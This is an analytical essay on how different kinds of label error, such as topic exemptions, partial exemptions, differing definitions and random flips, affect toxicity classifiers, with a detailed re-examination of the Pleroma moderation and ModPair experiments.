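Real annotators sometimes differ by more than a uniform shift in their ratings. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), scores from raters who consider religion important tracked the crowd's view of severity less closely than other raters' scores did. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that annotators outside a targeted group rated content about Asians less toxic than members of the group did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women more toxic, so no single new cut-off would reconcile the ratings.

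### Exemptions

Exempting a topic leaves most labels in the dataset unchanged but switches every toxic label within that topic to non-toxic. Bin Zia and colleagues sorted the local posts on their Pleroma servers into 13 topics. Politics made up 4.4% of the posts, and Perspective rated 31.4% of the political posts as toxic. In the 10,000-post example, that gives 440 political posts, 138 of them toxic. If a community exempts politics, those 138 posts are labeled non-toxic, which changes 1.4% of all labels.

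A perfect learner of this policy flags the 1,622 remaining toxic posts and nothing else. Against the policy's own labels its macro-F1 is 1.0. Against the original labels its precision is still 1.0 but its recall is 1,622 out of 1,760, or 92%. The F1 score is 0.959 for the toxic class and 0.992 for the non-toxic class, so the macro-F1 is 0.975. The same calculation for other topics on the Pleroma servers shows how much depends on the choice of topic:

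| Exempt topic | Posts on the topic | Toxic posts relabeled | Labels changed | Macro-F1 of a perfect learner, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not safe for work" content | 540 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.997 |
| Politics | 440 | 138 | 1.4% | 0.975 |
| Human rights, mainly gender | 370 | 171 | 1.7% | 0.969 |
| Profanity | 880 | 407 | 4.1% | 0.923 |

How much exempting a topic harms the classifier depends on how many toxic posts the topic contains, not on its total number of posts. Exempting "not safe for work" content does almost no harm because Perspective rated few of those posts toxic.

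With politics exempt, the classifier misses every toxic political post, which these averages don't show. It still classifies 69% of political posts correctly, because 302 of them are harmless. Its AUC against the original labels falls to 0.96 (counting ties as half). No single cut-off can separate the toxic political posts from harmless posts, since a perfect learner gives both the same score.

More training data does not help either. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) bounds the extra error of a classifier trained on wrong labels by a sum of terms. One term, which does not depend on the amount of data, is how much more often the best rule for the wrong labels errs than the best rule for the true labels, with both judged by the true labels. This term is 1.4 percentage points for the politics exemption (138 errors in 10,000 posts) and zero for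 random flips at any rate below one half. Flipping 1.4% of labels at random would therefore only raise the amount of data needed, by about 6%.

Random flips can also make linear discriminant analysis (LDA) less accurate, even with unlimited data. LDA fits a bell curve to each class and puts the boundary between them. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes, one with 10% of the examples, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. As the data grew, a nearest-neighbor classifier and a support vector machine approached the lowest possible error rate, 7.0%, but LDA stayed above it. After the flips, the rare class appears to make up 34% of the data, so LDA puts the boundary in the wrong place. Cannings and colleagues prove that LDA typically has this problem unless the classes are equally common, which toxic and non-toxic posts seldom are.

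A perfect learner applies the exemption only to posts about politics. A simple model may not, because whether an insult counts depends on the topic of the post. Logistic regression on word counts, the method that Bin Zia and colleagues used, can only add up a weight for each word. As an illustration, suppose it starts every post at −2 and adds 4 for each insult, so that one insult gives a total of 2, or a probability of 88%. To learn the exemption, it might give "election" a weight of −4. An insult in a post about an election then has a probability of 12%, as the policy requires. But a post with two insults and "election" totals 2, so the model flags it even though the policy exempts it. The model also fails to flag an insult in a post about a gaming club's election. Any purely additive model faces the same trade-off. A language model that uses the context of each word should do better.

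Exemptions can be unintentional. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that a language model used as an annotator may consistently misclassify certain topics, or do worse on particular linguistic styles or demographic groups. Annotators can also make the opposite error: if they mistake ordinary words of a dialect for insults, a classifier will learn to flag comments by people who speak it.

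### Topics where only some labels follow the exemption

Communities rarely have only one annotator, and not everyone follows the same unwritten rule. Suppose a share $w$ of the labels on political posts follow the exemption and the rest do not. A post then gets the toxic label only if its annotator ignores the exemption and also finds the post toxic. If the probability of a toxic label was $p$ without the exemption, it is now

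$$\tilde p = (1-w)\,p.$$

This is a special case of a formula by Menon and colleagues in which toxic labels flip at rate $w$ and non-toxic labels never flip. The learned probability falls below one half when

$$w > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

On each post, a classifier follows the more common label rather than splitting the difference between the two groups of annotators. For a post with $p = 0.9$, that label changes from toxic to non-toxic once $w$ passes 44%. The threshold is 17% for a more doubtful post with $p = 0.6$, and 50% for one that everybody else would call toxic. As the exemption spreads through a community, the classifier therefore stops flagging the doubtful political posts first and the blatant ones last.

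Cannings and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Where the flip rates for toxic and non-toxic labels at text $x$ are $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_0(x)$, and add up to less than 1, the best decision stays the same if

$$\frac{\eta_1(x)-\eta_0(x)}{(2p(x)-1)\,(1-\eta_0(x)-\eta_1(x))} < 1.$$

Setting $\eta_1 = w$ and $\eta_0 = 0$ gives the 44% threshold. If the two rates are equal, the left side is zero and the condition always holds. Careless labeling of political posts therefore does less harm than a partial exemption at the same rate. For example, if annotators flip 45% of both toxic and non-toxic labels on political posts, a post with $p = 0.6$ has a learned probability of 0.51, and the classifier still flags it, given enough data. If they flip only the toxic labels at that rate, the probability falls to 0.33 and the classifier doesn't flag it.

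Below the threshold, a mixed policy acts like ordinary noise and likewise requires more training data. At $w = 40\%$, a post with $p = 0.9$ has a learned probability of 0.54, just above 0.5. With 21 such posts in the training set, there would be a little over a one-in-three chance that most of their labels were wrong. With 2,100, that would almost never happen. At $w = 50\%$, the learned probability is 0.45, so more data makes the classifier more certain of the wrong answer.

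Near the threshold, a few labels can make a large difference. Suppose that without the exemption everyone would label the 138 toxic political posts toxic, and that the classifier cannot tell these posts apart. A classifier with enough data still flags all 138 if 55 of them (40%) carry the exempt label, but flags none if 70 do. Those 70 wrong labels, 0.7% of the total, cause as many errors as the full exemption, which changes all 138. Diochnos uses the same effect to show how an attacker can poison a training set. The learner in this example must give the same answer for every input in a group, so an attacker who flips just over half the labels in a group makes it wrong about the whole group. To reach a given error rate, the attacker needs to change only slightly more than half that share of the labels.

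A partial exemption shrinks the probabilities of all political posts by the same factor, so their order stays the same, but they can fall below posts on other topics that they used to outrank. At $w = 30\%$, a political post with $p = 0.9$ drops to 0.63, below a post on another topic at 0.7. A separate cut-off of 0.35 for political posts would restore the original decisions.

As with class-dependent noise, choosing that cut-off requires the flip rate, here $w$, or some trusted labels. The noisy labels alone do not determine $w$. A learned probability of 0.45 could come from a post with $p = 0.9$ in a community where half the labels follow an exemption, or from a post with $p = 0.45$ in a community with no exemption. According to *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023), no number of noisy labels determines the best rule for clean labels if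 the noise rates are unknown. The only exception it finds is a problem with two balanced classes.

An assumption about the topic can sometimes replace trusted labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies decisions such as hiring, where a biased labeler turns positive labels in a disadvantaged group into negative ones with some probability. If that probability passes a threshold, which is again 44% when the best possible rule is right 90% of the time, the classifier that best fits the labels rejects the whole group. Requiring the classifier to have the same recall in both groups, measured on the biased labels, prevents this and, under certain conditions, recovers the correct rule. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to error rates that vary from person to person.

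Blum and Stangl's conditions do not fit the politics example well. One condition is that positives are equally common in both groups, but 31% of political posts are toxic, compared with 17% of other posts. A complete exemption also leaves the topic with no toxic labels, so recall cannot be measured there.

### Labels for a different concept

Two sets of labels sometimes use the word "toxic" for different things. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) defines toxic text as text that explicitly targets other people and is at least mildly aggressive. Swearing at a broken printer is non-toxic under this definition because it targets nobody, but a Perspective annotator might well call it rude and therefore toxic.

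A single questionnaire can also measure different concepts. *Who and What?* (2026) asked annotators how toxic a post was, whether they were fine with seeing it, and whether a platform should remove it. Annotators who were fine with seeing a post rated it less toxic, and those who wanted it removed rated it more toxic. But the questions are still different, because a reader can find a post toxic and think it should stay up. A platform that trains a classifier on its moderators' removal decisions and calls the output a toxicity score is confusing whether a post should be removed with how toxic it is.

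Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,760 rude posts in the example attack somebody, and that another 300 posts attack somebody politely. Labels for "attacks a person" then differ from labels for "rude" on 1,060 posts, or 10.6%. A classifier that learned the attack labels perfectly would have a macro-F1 of 0.80 against the rudeness labels. Changing the cut-off, which would have reconciled the strict and lenient annotators, does not help here, because a classifier that scores posts by how likely they are to attack a person will not reliably rank swearing at a printer above a post about gardening. The differences are also spread across all topics, so relabelling one topic would not fix them, and somebody who wants a rudeness classifier has to collect rudeness labels.

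If two annotators have labeled the same posts, their disagreements can suggest how their policies differ. If one annotator is stricter, nearly all the disagreements should go in one direction and involve borderline posts. If one makes an exemption, the disagreements should cluster in a topic, and if the two have different concepts of toxicity, the disagreements should go in both directions across many topics. All of these patterns will be less clear in small samples.

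Chew and colleagues propose a more formal test for larger groups of annotators. If disagreement depends mainly on the item, the annotators are probably measuring the same thing. If it depends on who is labeling, or on which pairs of annotators accept each other's answers, they may be measuring different things. On the VariErr data, the result depended on the choice of reference labels, even though the task is less subjective than toxicity. When departures from the consensus label counted as errors, error rates varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30). When only labels that their own annotators later rejected counted as errors, the standard deviations were 0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators.

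### Where the wrong labels fall

The politics example shows that 70 wrong labels can do more lasting damage than thousands of random ones. Oyen and colleagues explain why in general terms. At each point in feature space (the space of all possible inputs, where similar inputs lie close together), label noise mixes the true class probabilities according to the flip rates at that point. The best decision changes only where a wrong class becomes more probable than the right one. Wrong labels spread evenly narrow the gap between the classes everywhere, but they don't reverse any decisions until the noise reaches the tipping point. The same number of wrong labels concentrated in one region can reverse the decision there and create a new boundary.

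Oyen and colleagues argue that labeling errors do the most harm on the clearest cases, where the true class is far more probable than its nearest rival. Annotators are more likely to mislabel borderline posts, but those errors change decisions that were already almost as likely to be wrong as right. If 100 similar posts are each toxic with probability 95%, a good classifier flags them all and is wrong about 5. If annotators label all 100 non-toxic, the classifier flags none and is wrong about 95, so the 95 wrong labels add 90 errors. If the probability is 55%, labeling all 100 non-toxic means 55 wrong labels but adds only 10 errors.

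This argument assumes that annotators mislabel every toxic post in the region. An attacker who stopped as soon as the decision flipped would need just over 45 wrong labels in the first case and just over 5 in the second. In both cases, each wrong label would cause about two extra errors. So with two classes, concentrating the wrong labels matters at least as much as aiming them at clear-cut posts.

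To test the theory, Oyen and colleagues used the same small network and artificial data as in their uniform-noise experiment. The data were clusters of points in two dimensions, some overlapping and some well separated. They compared five kinds of feature-dependent noise, raising the noise level in steps of 10 percentage points and repeating each run with five random seeds:

| Name | Points most likely to get a wrong label |
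|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All equally likely, but the wrong label is usually a plausible one |
| Resampling | Those least typical of their class |
| Inverse resampling | Those most typical of their class |
| GapMin | Those nearest a boundary between classes |
| GapMax | Those farthest from any boundary |

GapMax, the predicted worst case, clearly lowered accuracy on clean test labels at noise levels of 10% and 20%, well below the tipping point for uniform noise. Results for uniform-x were statistically indistinguishable from those for class-dependent noise. This suggests that the damage depends more on which points are mislabeled than on which wrong labels they get. The ranking was similar in five dimensions, although the gap between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew. Clusters of points are very different from text, so the experiment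 is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in toxicity classifiers.

A full topic exemption is close to the harmful pattern. It relabels blatant political insults as well as doubtful ones, and it creates a new boundary around politics. A difference in strictness mostly moves an existing boundary, so the wrong labels fall on posts near it. If the classifier has plenty of training data and is judged by the original labels, an exemption should therefore do more harm per wrong label than random flips. The topic's size limits the number of wrong labels, which for politics is 138 in 10,000 posts.

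## The Pleroma experiment: random flips compared with topic exemptions

Bin Zia and colleagues tested random flips and topic exemptions on the same 30 Pleroma servers. Flipping 25% of the training labels lowered their classifiers' average macro-F1 by 11.9%, while exempting each server's most popular topic lowered it by 4.7%. They attributed the difference to consistency, since an exemption leaves a server's labels with a single definition of toxicity. A simpler explanation is that the exemptions changed far fewer labels.

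### Thirty servers, thirty classifiers

Pleroma is free software for running a Twitter-like social network. Whoever installs it on a server becomes that server's administrator and decides what its users may post. Users can follow people on other servers, including those running compatible software such as Mastodon, and their own server then imports copies of those people's posts. Administrators therefore have to moderate posts from servers with different rules. On 26 of the 30 servers, most of the toxic posts were imported.

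Bin Zia and colleagues found 1,360 Pleroma servers and downloaded the public posts of 713 of them, up to 22 January 2021. Because Perspective limits how many posts a user can score, they labelled posts from only the 30 largest servers. These servers held 9.9 million unique posts, including 1.4 million written by local users. Perspective labelled 12.15% of posts toxic at the 0.5 cut-off. The researchers used these labels in place of the decisions that each server's administrator would have made.

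Each server got its own classifier, a logistic regression on word counts. This model ignores word order, so it gives "you are stupid" and "are you stupid" the same score. But it needs little computing power, which matters because many administrators run Pleroma on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. On a 16-core machine, training took an average of four minutes and 409 MB of memory. Each classifier was trained on 80% of the posts on its server, including imported ones, and tested on the other 20%. With the labels unchanged, every classifier had a macro-F1 above 0.8, and the average was 0.84.

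A typical administrator would have to label more than 10,000 posts to reach 0.80. Classifiers trained on a server's first 500 posts averaged 0.52, barely better than flagging nothing, and those trained on the first 10,000 averaged 0.75.

### What the two tests found

Bin Zia and colleagues flipped labels at random to imitate administrators' mistakes. For each server, they made five new training sets, with between 5% and 25% of the labels flipped. Macro-F1 fell gradually as the flip rate rose, with an average fall of 11.9% at the 25% rate. They state no averages for the lower rates, which they show only in a chart.

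To imitate differences in policy, Bin Zia and colleagues exempted each server's most popular topic other than "general conversation", labelling every post on it non-toxic. An adult server, for instance, is unlikely to label sexual posts toxic, and on the adult server my.dirtyhobby.xyz the exempt topic was "not safe for work" content. On spinster.xyz, a feminist server, it was human rights, which in these posts mostly means gender.

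Both falls appear to be relative to the starting score, so 11.9% means 11.9% of 0.84, not 11.9 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, Bin Zia and colleagues describe a rise from 0.84 to 0.89 as 5.9%, which is correct only as a relative change. If so, average macro-F1 fell from 0.84 to about 0.74 with 25% flips and to about 0.80 with exemptions.

A drop of 0.10 in macro-F1 can make a large difference to moderators. Suppose that 1,215 of 10,000 posts are toxic, and a classifier catches 850 of them while also flagging 300 harmless posts. Its macro-F1 is 0.84. If it catches the same 850 but flags 950 harmless posts, its macro-F1 is 0.74, and more than half of the posts it flags are harmless.

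Flipping 25% of the labels hurt the classifiers more than the loss of usable data would explain. At that rate, a training set should be about as useful as a clean set a quarter of its size. The servers held at least 330,000 posts each on average, so the average training set had at least 265,000, and a quarter of that is about 66,000. Yet the classifiers trained on flipped labels scored 0.74, about the same as classifiers trained on 10,000 clean labels. A few very large servers pull the average size up, which probably explains part of the gap. The model is another likely cause, because a few flipped labels can decide its weight for a rare word. Also, the guarantee that random flips don't change which classifier is best does not apply to macro-F1.

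### How many labels changed

Random flips at 25% make a quarter of all labels wrong, whereas an exemption can change only the labels of toxic posts on one topic. Bin Zia and colleagues do not report how many labels the exemptions changed, but their breakdown of local posts by topic allows a rough estimate. Toxic posts on the topic make up less than 2% of all local posts for 11 of the 12 topics that could have been exempt, and 4.1% for profanity. These figures pool all 30 servers, and a server's favourite topic presumably takes up more of its own posts, so the exemptions probably changed a larger share of labels. That share still cannot exceed the share of toxic posts on a server, which was between 7% and 23% on most servers.

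The exemptions may have done more harm per wrong label than random flips. If the loss grew linearly with the flip rate, a fall of 4.7% would correspond to flipping about 10% of labels. On a server where 12.15% of posts are toxic, an exemption could change 10% of labels only if the exempted topic contained about four-fifths of the toxic posts. In the pooled figures, profanity contains 22% of them, and no other eligible topic contains half as many.

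The straight line is a guess, however. In the image experiments by Khan and Abusaqer, at least a third of the linear models' performance loss at 20% noise had already occurred at 5%. If the Pleroma classifiers behaved similarly, a few random flips would do more harm than the straight line implies. Bin Zia and colleagues write that the exempted models did "far better" than those with random noise. If that was true even at 5% flips, then those flips lowered performance by more than 4.7%, and the harm per wrong label could be about equal for the two kinds of error. So the experiment doesn't show which kind is worse at the same rate.

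One server might account for much of the average loss from exemptions. On my.dirtyhobby.xyz, 93.4% of posts were about sex and 80.7% were toxic. If the exemption covered every post about sex, it changed at least 74% of the server's labels. A classifier that learned this policy perfectly would have a macro-F1 of at best 0.25 against the original labels, down from the 0.95 that the server's classifier scored before the exemption. That drop would lower the average over 30 servers by 0.023, more than half of the overall fall of 0.04. But the exemption may have been much narrower. The "not safe for work" topic contained only about 2,500 toxic local posts across all 30 servers, and a separate topic covered "sex talks and online cams". Results for each server, along with the number of labels changed, would resolve this.

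It is also unclear whether the exemptions applied to imported posts. The topic breakdown covers local posts, about 14% of the total, but the classifiers also trained on imported posts. If only local posts on the favourite topic changed labels, the noise rates were even lower.

### Which labels the exempted classifiers had to match

Bin Zia and colleagues describe making new training sets for the exemptions, which suggests that the test posts kept their original Perspective labels, but they don't say so directly. If the test labels also followed the exemption, the 4.7% would mean something quite different.

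If the test labels were the original ones, the pooled topic figures imply that a classifier that learned the exemption perfectly would lose between 0.3% and 7.7% of its macro-F1, depending on the topic, and about 2% on average. The measured 4.7% is well within that range, especially as servers' users post more than average about their server's favourite topic. Much of the loss would then occur because the policy was consistent enough for the classifier to learn it well, and the loss would be small because few posts were affected.

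If the test labels followed the exemption, a perfect learner would lose nothing. The 4.7% would then reflect both how badly a model that adds up a weight for each word handles a rule that depends on the topic and the smaller number of toxic posts left to learn from. That would make Bin Zia and colleagues' explanation more convincing, because learning a consistent policy raises a classifier's score only if the test labels follow that policy.

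A server administrator who exempts one topic can still train a classifier with an average macro-F1 of around 0.80, and even very careless labelling gives about 0.74. A policy difference confined to one topic usually seems to lower overall macro-F1 less than getting a quarter of all labels wrong.

The evidence for this is limited to one model and one cut-off. Bin Zia and colleagues repeated their experiments on how well classifiers transfer between servers and how much training data they need, with a support vector machine and with a stricter Perspective cut-off of 0.8, and got similar results. They did not repeat the experiments with flips or exemptions.

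### Perspective in place of administrators

Perspective's labels are unusually easy to learn because a model computes them from the text alone, so the same text always gets the same label. Human annotators are less consistent. Arhin and colleagues measured 86% self-agreement, which would correspond to random slips on about 8% of posts and would raise the amount of data needed by about 40%, even without added noise. If the experiment had used administrators' own labels, the starting score would therefore probably have been below 0.84, and the simulated flips would have added to existing mistakes.

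Bin Zia and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective applies one standard to every server, and they added the flips and exemptions to compensate. But exempting a server's favourite topic is a guess at its real policy. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web* that the terms of service of spinster.xyz ban pornography, hate, violence and harassment. The experiment relabelled every post about gender on that server as non-toxic, presumably including abuse of women. The real administrator would probably have removed some of those posts.

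Real policies also differ on more than one topic. Hassan and colleagues counted how many other servers each server blocks. The administrator of freespeechextremist.com, which promotes free speech, blocked none, although 97 other servers blocked it. The administrator of spinster.xyz blocked 45. An administrator who tolerates nearly everything differs from Perspective on many topics, and the 4.7% figure does not cover that case.

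Few administrators seem to judge individual posts at all, so it seems unlikely that many would label 10,000 of them. Blocking an entire server made up 62.8% of the moderation actions that Hassan and colleagues recorded, and 95.8% of the users on blocked servers whose posts they could score were not harmful by their measure. In *Will Admins Cope?*, Anaobi, Raman and colleagues (2023) followed 1,740 Pleroma servers for ten months and found that 66.9% used only the moderation rules that come with the software. Administrators who acted against another server did so an average of 82.3 days after first contact.

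Anaobi and colleagues found that 71.6% of servers had a single administrator. This supports the experiment's assumption of a consistent policy, since one person is more likely than a committee to apply the same policy throughout.

### Content warnings as labels

The study also tested one set of labels that came from people, the content warnings that hide a post behind a short notice until the reader clicks on it. Bin Zia and colleagues hoped that these warnings, which 5.4% of posts carried, might spare administrators the work of labelling. They trained a second classifier for each server to predict the warnings. Most of these classifiers scored 0.6 or below, and only two exceeded 0.7. The average with Perspective labels was 0.84, which was 40% higher, so the average with content warnings was about 0.60.

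A classifier that never predicts a warning would have a macro-F1 of about 0.49, so 0.60 is a poor result. It is also well below the 0.74 that classifiers reached with 25% of Perspective's labels flipped, although the two scores are not directly comparable because the 0.60 was measured against the warnings. The 0.60 shows that warnings are hard to predict from the words in a post, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect toxic posts.

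Warnings and toxicity were almost unrelated. Cohen's kappa between the warnings and Perspective's labels was 0.01, barely above chance. The two agreed on about 84% of posts, which is about what unrelated labels with the same frequencies would produce, because most posts were neither toxic nor behind a warning. A kappa of 0.01 implies that about 14% of posts with a warning were toxic, compared with 12% of all posts.

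People use content warnings for many purposes, which largely explains the low agreement. According to Fedi.Tips' *How to use Content Warnings (CWs) on Mastodon and the Fediverse*, warnings are optional and only a post's author can add one. People use them for upsetting news, film spoilers and nudity, and by strong tradition for politics and religion. An open letter from the Mastodon Community (2020) also lists illness, food (to protect readers with eating disorders) and jokes, where the warning gives the setup and the hidden text the punchline. Someone can therefore correctly put a warning on a recipe without considering it toxic.

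The Mastodon Community wrote the letter to object to a dataset by Matteo Zignani and colleagues, who had treated posts with warnings as "inappropriate". The publisher, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), later withdrew the dataset paper. AAAI's *Statement of Removal* (2022) cites breaches of privacy and of servers' terms of service as the reasons and does not mention the labels.

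Bin Zia and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to differences between users in what they find sensitive, which is probably part of the explanation. Thousands of users followed their own habits, and the classifier had no information about who had written each post, so two similar posts could have different labels for no reason visible in the text. Even if each user were perfectly consistent, the combined labels would look partly random from the text alone. Some warnings probably also referred to an attached picture, which a text-only model cannot process.

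This limits the idea that consistent policies do little harm. A classifier can easily learn a topic exemption when everyone on a server follows it and the topic shows in the words. When many people with different policies label the same collection of posts, the words provide much less information about the labels.

### Voting with borrowed classifiers

Because labels are scarce, Bin Zia and colleagues built ModPair, a system that lets servers share their classifiers. Each server publishes a list of the words in its posts, weighted by how often they occur and how distinctive they are. Other servers compare this list with their own, pick the three servers with the most similar vocabulary, and download their classifiers. Each post is then classified by a majority vote of those three, excluding the server's own classifier. The servers exchange only word lists and models, which average 3.2 MB,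 and no posts or labels.

They then repeated the flips and exemptions with ModPair. Borrowed classifiers lost 4.4% of their macro-F1 with 25% flips and 2.2% with exemptions. The table converts the reported percentages into approximate scores:

| Training labels | Server's own classifier | Three borrowed classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 25% flipped at random | 0.74 | 0.85 |
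| Favourite topic exempt | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Three borrowed classifiers with a quarter of their labels flipped thus did slightly better than a server's own classifier with no flips at all.

Voting helps against random flips because the flips on different servers are independent. Several wrong labels may lead one classifier to treat a harmless word as an insult, but the other two were probably trained on different wrong labels and can outvote it. If each of three classifiers is wrong about 15% of posts, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 6%. Real classifiers share many errors, for instance on sarcasm, so the gain is smaller.

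Some of the advantage probably comes from larger training sets rather than voting. ModPair needed only 10 classifiers for all 30 servers, so several servers must have borrowed the same ones. The classifier from kitty.social, one of the larger servers, averaged 0.89 on the other servers by itself, the same as ModPair's average. Bin Zia and colleagues did not report how a single borrowed classifier performs with flipped labels, so their results cannot separate the effect of voting from the effect of more data.

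Duplicate posts may also have helped. The average toxic post appeared on three servers, so a borrowed classifier may have been trained on some of the posts it was later tested on. Bin Zia and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates. With 25% of labels flipped, a majority vote of three classifiers that had all memorised the same post would mislabel it 16% of the time, compared with 25% for one classifier.

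Voting can either override or preserve a server's topic exemption. Suppose a server exempts politics and borrows classifiers from three other servers. If only one of them also exempts politics, the other two classifiers outvote it and flag toxic political posts, which restores Perspective's decisions and overrides the borrowing server's policy. If at least two of them exempt politics, the vote preserves the exemption.

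Bin Zia and colleagues favour the second explanation, attributing the small loss to servers with similar vocabulary having similar favourite topics, so that the borrowed classifiers have the same exemptions. Shared exemptions would raise the score only if the test labels followed them too. Against the original labels, three classifiers with the same exemption would all miss the same toxic posts, so voting could not correct the errors. If the test labels were the original ones, the small loss is better explained by borrowed classifiers with different exemptions outvoting each other.

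An administrator deciding whether to use ModPair needs to know which of these happened. A vote that cancels exemptions suits someone who wants every server to follow Perspective, but it takes away a community's choice of what to allow. Bin Zia and colleagues warn that if a few servers' classifiers spread widely, they could bias moderation everywhere and outweigh models from fringe communities.

### A larger study of the same posts

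Agarwal, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Moderation for Interoperable Social Networks*, applied a model that reads each post alongside others in the same conversation to the same Pleroma data. They covered all 713 servers and again used Perspective's scores as the reference. They tested neither flips nor exemptions, so their work does not replicate the noise experiment, but it does support the case for borrowing a larger server's model. On the smallest quarter of servers, with fewer than about 1,300 posts each, local classifiers detected no toxic posts. Starting from a larger server's model and continuing to train it on local posts raised the reported macro-F1 to 0.88.

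These scores are not comparable with the 2022 ones. Agarwal and colleagues report 97% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0 for the small servers, but a classifier that flags nothing and is right 97% of the time has a macro-F1 of 0.49, so the zero is probably the F1 score for the toxic class alone. They also state that most of the local models from 2022 scored 0.6 or less, but that was the result for content warnings. With Perspective's labels, all 30 scored above 0.8.

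The comparison with BERT also doesn't show how the flips or exemptions would have affected a language model. BERT's accuracy was 84.87% and its macro-F1 was 0.459, exactly the scores a classifier would get by calling every post non-toxic if 15.13% of posts were toxic. BERT had apparently learned to flag nothing, even with Perspective's labels unchanged.

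## Random and patterned label errors compared at the same rate

When the same share of labels is wrong, patterned errors usually harm a text classifier more than random ones if there are many classes. With two classes, as in toxicity, the few available comparisons conflict. Much depends on whether the wrong labels fall on clear-cut or doubtful texts, and on whether a model can learn the pattern behind them. A topic exemption relabels clear-cut posts by a learnable rule, so at the same noise rate it should do more harm than random flips, provided the original labels remain the reference. This would reverse the ordering on Pleroma, where random flips did more harm.

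### Errors that go to the most confusable answer

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both kinds of error on a text classifier called Laya. Laya reads a message, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. For example, it can estimate how likely a support request is to be about each of twelve topics. A language model wrote each of the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages to fit a given answer.

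Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. For random errors, they chose any other label on the list with equal probability. For patterned errors, they always used the same wrong label, the most plausible one according to models trained on clean labels. A message about login problems, for example, would get the label for password problems.

With clean labels, Laya got 86.9% of the test messages right, and a logistic regression on word and character counts got 85.9%. The table gives the losses in percentage points:

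| Wrong labels | Where they point | Laya | Word-count model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any other answer | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 20% | Any other answer | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40% | Any other answer | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20% | Most confusable answer | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 40% | Most confusable answer | not run | 35.1 |

At a 20% error rate, errors towards the confusable answer lowered Laya's performance more than twice as much as random errors did, and the word-count model's about one and a half times as much. Each kind of error changed 548 labels, so the number of errors cannot explain the difference.

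Each of Laya's losses comes from a single training run. The 0.2-point loss at 10% is compatible with a range from a 1.7-point loss to a 1.4-point gain. The gap at 20% is harder to attribute to chance, since four runs on clean labels differed by only 0.1 points, although noisy runs may vary more. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable answers from those that models trained on clean labels scored as plausible for the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage. They warn that their synthetic data are not evidence about human labels.

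Laya was about as confident after 20% confusable errors as after 20% random ones, although its accuracy was four points lower with the confusable errors. The average probability of its top answer was about 72% after confusable errors and 71% after random ones.

Concentration alone explains part of the gap. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers and a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. Random errors split evenly among the $k-1$ wrong answers, so the correct label leads each of them by

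$$(1-\eta) - \frac{\eta}{k-1}.$$

If all the errors go to one wrong answer, the correct label leads that answer by only $1-2\eta$. The table shows the lead in both cases:

| Possible answers | 20% wrong, random | 20% wrong, one answer | 40% wrong, random | 40% wrong, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

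A lead of 0.20 is small enough to explain why the word-count model lost 35.1 points at 40%.

The confusable answer may do extra harm because it is hard to tell from the right one even with clean labels. Khan and Misri did not test a version in which each answer had a fixed, randomly chosen wrong partner, so they cannot separate this effect from concentration. A rough calculation suggests that confusability does add harm. The amount of data a model needs grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a lead of 0.60 should make the training set worth about 36% as many clean messages. Khan and Misri estimate 16% for the confusable errors and 39% for the random ones, though both estimates come from single runs.

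More training data reduced the harm from random errors. With 20% random errors, Laya lost 5.6 points when using half of the training messages and 3.4 when using all of them. There was no matching run for confusable errors, so it is unclear whether extra data helps less when errors follow a pattern.

Real disagreements between labellers seem to fall between random and patterned errors. A language model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On multiple-choice questions, it disagreed 33 times and gave the confusable answer in 16 of those cases, compared with about 9 expected if it had picked wrong answers at random. At a noise rate of 3.5%, Khan and Misri's results imply a loss of about 0.1 points if the errors are random and 1.3 if they all go to the confusable answer.

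### What a pattern can be when there are two classes

A toxicity label has only one wrong value, so random flips and errors towards the most confusable answer are the same thing, as the last row of the table of leads shows. Laya's gap between 3.4 and 7.4 points therefore does not apply to toxicity.

Errors in toxicity labels can therefore be patterned only in which posts are mislabeled. Under a topic exemption, these are toxic posts on the exempt subject, while a lenient annotator mislabels the toxic posts closest to the boundary between toxic and non-toxic. The useful experiments for toxicity are those that vary which texts are mislabeled.

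### Errors made by labelling rules

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, BERT lost only about 10% of its accuracy on English news sorted into four topics after the researchers replaced 70% of the labels at random. On news in Hausa, a West African language, it lost up to 35% with 50% of the labels wrong. The Hausa errors came from keyword rules, which gave similar texts similar wrong labels. One rule labeled a text "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or its capital.

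In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) repeated the test with labels generated by rules and averaged the results of five runs. BERT's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 47.0% on Hausa and from 76.2% to 64.7% on Yorùbá, both West African languages. In the Yorùbá data, 33% of the labels were wrong. They did not test random errors because they considered BERT's robustness to them established.

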